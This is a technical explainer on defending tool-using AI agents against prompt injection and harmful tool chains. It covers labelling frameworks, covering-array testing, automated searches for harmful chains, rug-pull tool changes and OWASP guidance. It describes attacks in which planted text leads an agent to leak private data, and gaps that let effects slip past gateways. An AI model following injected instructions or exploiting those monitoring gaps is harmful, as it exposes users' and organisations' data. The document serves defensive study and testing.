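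CaMeL appears to be further from everyday use. According to *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored 2026 SC Media article, no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. Microsoft's framework is now at least a partial exception for the two-model pattern.

Companies can more easily buy or build policy engines that check each tool call. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from specialists at the SANS Institute and Amazon Web Services, who recommend blocking every call that no rule explicitly allows and advise against letting any one component complete the lethal trifecta. An engine that checks only the current call would miss many chains. To catch them, it needs labels from earlier calls, which Microsoft's gateway supplies.

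### Harm that passes the checks

A wrong label can defeat any of these systems. Microsoft's framework treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the most permissive choice. If the office forgot to label `read_files`, the framework would let the agent send the payroll to anyone. APPA treats such data as unknown and blocks a sensitive call until something establishes the data's labels. This is safer but will interrupt more work while the office is still labelling its tools.

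Labels can also be wrong because they rest on a reasonable but false assumption. GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as trusted, but an employee may have pasted a stranger's bug report into one of those files.

Policies can be incomplete even when the labels are correct. In Kravchenko and colleagues' corporate tests, 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against two versions of FIDES in Microsoft's framework. The APPA team wrote the policies for those versions and left out rules the tasks needed, such as limits on exact recipients. The result is therefore weak evidence against FIDES itself, but it shows how much a deployment depends on its policy.

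The software also can't detect some effects. A gateway for MCP traffic doesn't detect the use of file and web tools built into a code editor, or the image requests that carried data out in the EchoLeak attack. It may record the call to `run_tests` but not what the test code does on the computer. AGATE reports that in one deployment, an effect was observed about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and the system had recorded no event for it. FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of which calls to make. If the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds a certain amount, the supplier learns something about the budget just by receiving an email.

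Finally, an agent can do harm even when it is allowed to use the data and the user is allowed to make the request. When the user asked for the archives to be deleted, no untrusted text was in the context and no data left the computer, so neither the trust rule nor the reader rule would have saved the patent application. The reader rule would also let the agent send a customer the wrong delivery date for her own order. To catch such errors, the office has to check the result, for example by comparing the date in the reply with the one in the order record.

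## Testing combinations and reviewing again when tools change

A closure program works from the labels and rules that reviewers give it, so it can't detect a missing label or a bug in the software that should block a call. Testers have to run the system to find these errors, but the office agent has too many possible sequences of calls for them to run more than a small sample.

### Covering arrays

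A covering array is a set of tests in which every *t*-way combination of settings appears at least once, where *t* is the number of settings that testers consider together. Suppose they vary who wrote the email, what data the agent reads and which outlet it uses, with two choices for each. That makes eight full combinations, but four tests include every pair of choices:

| Test | Sender | Private data | Outlet |
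|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known customer | Company file | `send_email` |
| 2 | Known customer | Customer record | `create_event` |
| 3 | Stranger | Company file | `create_event` |
| 4 | Stranger | Customer record | `send_email` |

None of the four tests combines a stranger, a company file and `send_email`, which is the attack on the office worker. If the agent fails only in that case, all four tests pass. To catch that failure, the testers need to cover every 3-way combination, which here means running all eight tests. Covering arrays save more work when there are more settings. Ten settings with two choices each have 1,024 possible combinations, but six tests can cover all the pairs.

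These arrays ignore order. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) introduced sequence covering arrays, which account for it, in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*. Each test contains every event exactly once, and any *t* events occur in every possible order somewhere in the set of tests, though other events may come between them. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* explains that the failures in past reports usually depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another. The same is true of an agent, because a stranger's email stays in its context for later calls.

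Kuhn and colleagues' set for four events looks like this when the events are four of the office agent's tools:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox` | `send_email` | `read_files` | `write_file` |
| 2 | `read_files` | `read_inbox` | `write_file` | `send_email` |
| 3 | `read_files` | `send_email` | `write_file` | `read_inbox` |
| 4 | `write_file` | `read_inbox` | `read_files` | `send_email` |
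| 5 | `write_file` | `send_email` | `read_files` | `read_inbox` |
| 6 | `send_email` | `read_inbox` | `write_file` | `read_files` |

Any three of the four tools appear in all six of their possible orders. In test 4, for example, the agent reads the mail, then the files, and then sends an email. Covering both orders of every pair is easier, because one list of the tools and its reverse are always enough.

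### How many tests a sequence array needs

A 3-way set needs at least six tests, because three events have 3! = 6 orders and each test can contain only one of those orders. Likewise, a *t*-way set needs at least *t*! tests, so a 4-way set needs at least 24.

Beyond that minimum, the number of tests needed grows slowly as testers add events. Any particular order of *t* events occurs in one out of every *t*! possible tests, so at every stage some test covers at least 1/*t*! of the orders not yet covered. With *n* events, there are fewer than *n*ᵗ ordered selections to cover, so fewer than *n*ᵗ(1 − 1/*t*!)ᵏ remain after *k* well-chosen tests. Once that bound falls to one, every order has been covered. Reaching that point takes at most about *t*! × *t* × ln *n* tests, which grows only with the logarithm of *n* when *t* is fixed.

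For 3-way coverage, the exact version of this argument guarantees that 37 tests are enough for 10 events and 76 for 100 events. Kuhn and colleagues' program does better. It generates many random tests, keeps the one that covers the most new sequences, adds the reverse of that test, and repeats. These are some of the sizes it reached:

| Events | Possible orders of all events | Tests for 3-way coverage | Tests for 4-way coverage |
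|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,320 | 12 | 56 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 22 | 134 |
| 80 | 7.2 × 10¹¹⁸ | 42 | 264 |

A better program could shrink these sets, but their size would still grow at least logarithmically. To prove this, Kuhn and colleagues picked one event and recorded, for each test, which other events came before it. In a 3-way set, those records form an ordinary covering array for pairs, and the size of such arrays must grow with the logarithm of *n*. A later paper, *Sequence covering arrays*, uses the same connection to derive further lower bounds.

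Kuhn and colleagues tried the method on a confidential system in which testers connect five devices to a laptop by hand. Its eight-step procedure had about 7,000 meaningfully different valid orders, too many to run. The testers started from 12 orders of seven steps and rearranged the impossible ones, such as those that ran a scan before opening the application. They found several errors that no pair of steps could explain, so a two-test set would have missed them.

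At 15 minutes a test, the office could run the 12 tests for its eight tools in three hours, or the 56 tests for 4-way coverage in 14 hours. Reviewing all 512 three-call sequences would take 128 hours. Each event occurs only once per test, so the tests leave out the attack that uses `fetch_page` twice. The testers could include it by treating "download a planted page" and "download a page whose address carries text" as two events, which would make nine events and require 14 tests for 3-way coverage.

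### Why passing is weak evidence

Nobody was trying to make the laptop's devices fail, whereas an attacker chooses the wording of the planted text. Testers can list all eight tools but not every possible wording. The tools' arguments vary too, so a test where the agent reads one file and writes to one recipient leaves every other pairing of file and recipient untried.

The model may also behave differently the next time it receives the same text. If an agent discloses data in 10% of runs of a particular test, testers who run it once will miss the problem 90% of the time, and testers who run it ten times will still miss it 35% of the time. They would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating all 56 tests that many times would take 1,624 runs and still cover only one wording of each test.

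A passed test is stronger evidence when it tests the software around the agent. A tester can replay calls in a fixed order, without a model, and check that the gateway closes the outlets once a session has used both a U tool and a P tool. Fixed rules should produce the same result every time, so one run of each order is enough for those labels and arguments. These tests would be a good use of the office's three hours.

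### Searching for harmful chains

Most orders in a covering array serve no harmful purpose. An automated search instead starts with a harm and looks for a chain that produces it. In STAC, Li and colleagues gave the planning model one of ten kinds of failure to aim for. If a call in the resulting chain failed in the simulated environment, a verifier changed its arguments, reordered the steps or substituted another tool.

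Real attackers would seldom have as much information about the tools and data as STAC's planner had, but reviewers do. Li and colleagues name security testing before release as one setting where having this information is realistic. Reviewers checking only whether a chain exists can stop after the verifier stage, without trying to persuade an agent to run the chain.

Running the calls matters because a tool's documentation may not show what it will accept. On 390 shared cases, STAC succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a rival method that planned from documentation alone, though the methods also differed in other ways.

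A search like this could find the loss of the patent application, which none of the office's three closure rules covers. The reviewers could then add a rule for it and rerun the chain as a test after every change. They should search in a copy of the office with invented data and disconnected outlets, because a successful search deletes or discloses something.

A search that finds nothing doesn't show how much it missed. The model that plans the chains may miss the same ones as the people who wrote the rules, and a search with more computing time might find a chain.

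### Changes that can invalidate an approval

An approval applies to the tools, credentials and data that the reviewers examined. Several ordinary changes can make it out of date:

| Change | Example in the office | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Marketing adds a tool for public posts | Adds S |
| Changed description | An update rewrites the text that the model receives about `create_event` | Possibly none, but the new text may contain instructions |
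| Wider credential | `read_files` can now open the payroll | None, because the tool already has P |
| New data source | Customers can upload documents to the company's store | Adds U to `read_files` |

The wider credential is easy to miss because it doesn't change the closure. But the office may have accepted an unsafe set on the condition that a person approves each message, and it may not want to rely on that person when the payroll is at stake. So reviewers should recheck every exception that involves the changed tool.

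Some changes are deliberate attacks. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after an audit. The paper's remedies include signing tool descriptions and identifying software packages by their exact contents. A client that stores a fingerprint of each approved description can detect any change in the text, but not new code on a remote server that keeps the old description. An office that depends on such a server therefore has to trust the server's operator or limit what the tool can receive.

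Replacing the model makes the test results out of date, since different models in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues disclosed data at very different rates with the same three tools. The closure stays the same because it already assumes that the model can pass any result to any tool.

### Reviewing only what changed

The office doesn't have to repeat the whole review after each change. It can work through three steps:

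1. Relabel the tool, credential or data source that changed.
2. Recompute the closure for every agent that uses it, and for any agent that shares stored files with those agents.
3. Compare the minimal unsafe sets with the previous list and examine only the new ones.

When a change adds a tool or a label, any set without the changed tool has the same labels as before, so its old verdict still applies unless outsiders' text can now reach files that the set reads. A new closure rule can affect any toolset, so the program has to check them all again.

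For example, the first half of the divided office agent has `read_inbox`, `read_files`, `query_customers` and `write_file`, and its labels are U, P and W. The closure adds a file whose contents an outsider chose, but it doesn't add disclosure or code execution. Marketing wants to add `post_update`, which posts to the company's public channel and returns only a confirmation. The reviewers label it S.

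When the program recomputes the closure, U, P and S together produce disclosure. The only new minimal unsafe set is `read_inbox` with `post_update`, because `read_inbox` supplies both U and P. The review takes half an hour, with 15 minutes for the label and 15 for the set. Reviewing the eight new ordered pairs would take two hours, and reviewing the 61 new three-call sequences would take more than 15 hours.

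The office has several ways to respond:

- **Put `post_update` in the other half.** Those tools already have the labels U, S and X, so another S adds nothing to the closure. The agent can then post about public web pages but not about internal documents.
- **Restrict the posts to a short list of fixed messages.** This would suit announcements of holiday closures, and the choice among ten messages can reveal very little. Marketing probably wants more.
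- **Remove `read_inbox` from the first half.** The remaining labels are P, W and S, which look safe. But the agent could previously read mail and write files, so a stranger's instructions may already be among the company's documents. If the reviewers include that possibility, `read_files` brings in U and the closure produces disclosure again. Somebody would have to check or isolate the old files first.

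Suppose the office refuses the addition, and a later version of `post_update` also returns the public's replies, so the tool has U as well as S. In the first half, it would form two more minimal unsafe sets, one with `read_files` and one with `query_customers`. The other half would still have none. Without a private-data tool there, the agent can't disclose private data, and without a file-writing tool, it can't save an outsider's code where `run_tests` would run it.

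### What current guidance requires

Published guidance is more likely to describe harmful tool chains than to require anyone to check toolsets for them. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, explains that its entry on tool misuse, ASI02, covers legitimate tools used in harmful sequences that stay "in policy".

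Most of the remedies concern single tools. In *OWASP ASI02*, Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues summarise the entry for Galileo, which sells monitoring software for agents. Their checklist limits each tool's permissions, call rates and network destinations, and requires a person to confirm destructive calls. For chains, they recommend logging every call and watching for unusual patterns. These measures can reveal a problem during or after a session, but they don't show whether an agent should have those tools together.

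OWASP comes closer to combination review with its principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* advises organisations to use the list for threat modelling before they deploy an agent. A careful threat model would include combinations, but an organisation could follow the list without ever judging its toolset as a whole. OWASP's advice on repeated review is firmer. Sotiropoulos recommends fixed versions and regular attack exercises, and warns against treating assurance as "one and done".

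The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a threat-modelling method called MAESTRO in 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers and has analysts look for threats that cross them. Analysts may find a dangerous pair of tools this way, but two tools in the same layer can be just as dangerous together. The method also doesn't require a check of the toolset before approval.

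NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is more general. It organises the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Shen and colleagues found that it lists no operational threats, so it doesn't specifically require either kind of tool review. NIST staff helped review the OWASP list, but that doesn't make the list's advice a NIST requirement.

Shen and colleagues claim that no existing framework can precisely express the risks of combining several tools. This is a little unfair to OWASP, whose entry on tool misuse includes chains of individually harmless calls. The researchers were also presenting their own catalogue as the way to fill the gap. But they are right that a category as broad as "tool misuse" gives reviewers little help in deciding which two tools to separate.

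The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification sets rules on input checks, access and confirmation for single tools and calls. When a user connects a second server, the specification doesn't require the application to check what the two servers make possible together. When a server sends notice that its tools have changed, it would be natural to review the combination again, but the specification leaves that to the application.

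### Who can refuse a pair

An organisation that wants to review combinations therefore has to decide for itself who approves or rejects them. In the office, customer support needs `read_inbox` and marketing needs `post_update`. Each team can show that its own tool passed review. If each team decides only about its own tool, the agent will end up with both. If either team can veto the other's tool, the outcome depends on which team installed its tool first or has more influence.

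One person who is responsible for the agent's whole toolset and can overrule both teams should make the decision. That person shouldn't work for either team, for the same reason a buyer shouldn't authorise their own payments. Whoever is responsible for the customer records should also have a say, since a leak would expose those records whichever team wanted the tool. `post_update` stays off until the decision is made.

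Sometimes it will be right to allow the pair with a safeguard, such as a person approving every post. Reviewers should then record who accepted the risk and under what conditions. The exception should end when either tool's labels or credentials change, because temporary exceptions without a set end tend to become permanent.

The authority to refuse a pair also needs technical enforcement, because an employee who can connect any MCP server can ignore a refusal. The office could allow connections only through a gateway that blocks unapproved servers. It would also help if the person who refuses a pair could offer an alternative. Here, marketing staff could use `post_update` in the other half of the divided agent and type in any internal figures they wanted to publish, so an employee would choose each figure before the agent could post it.
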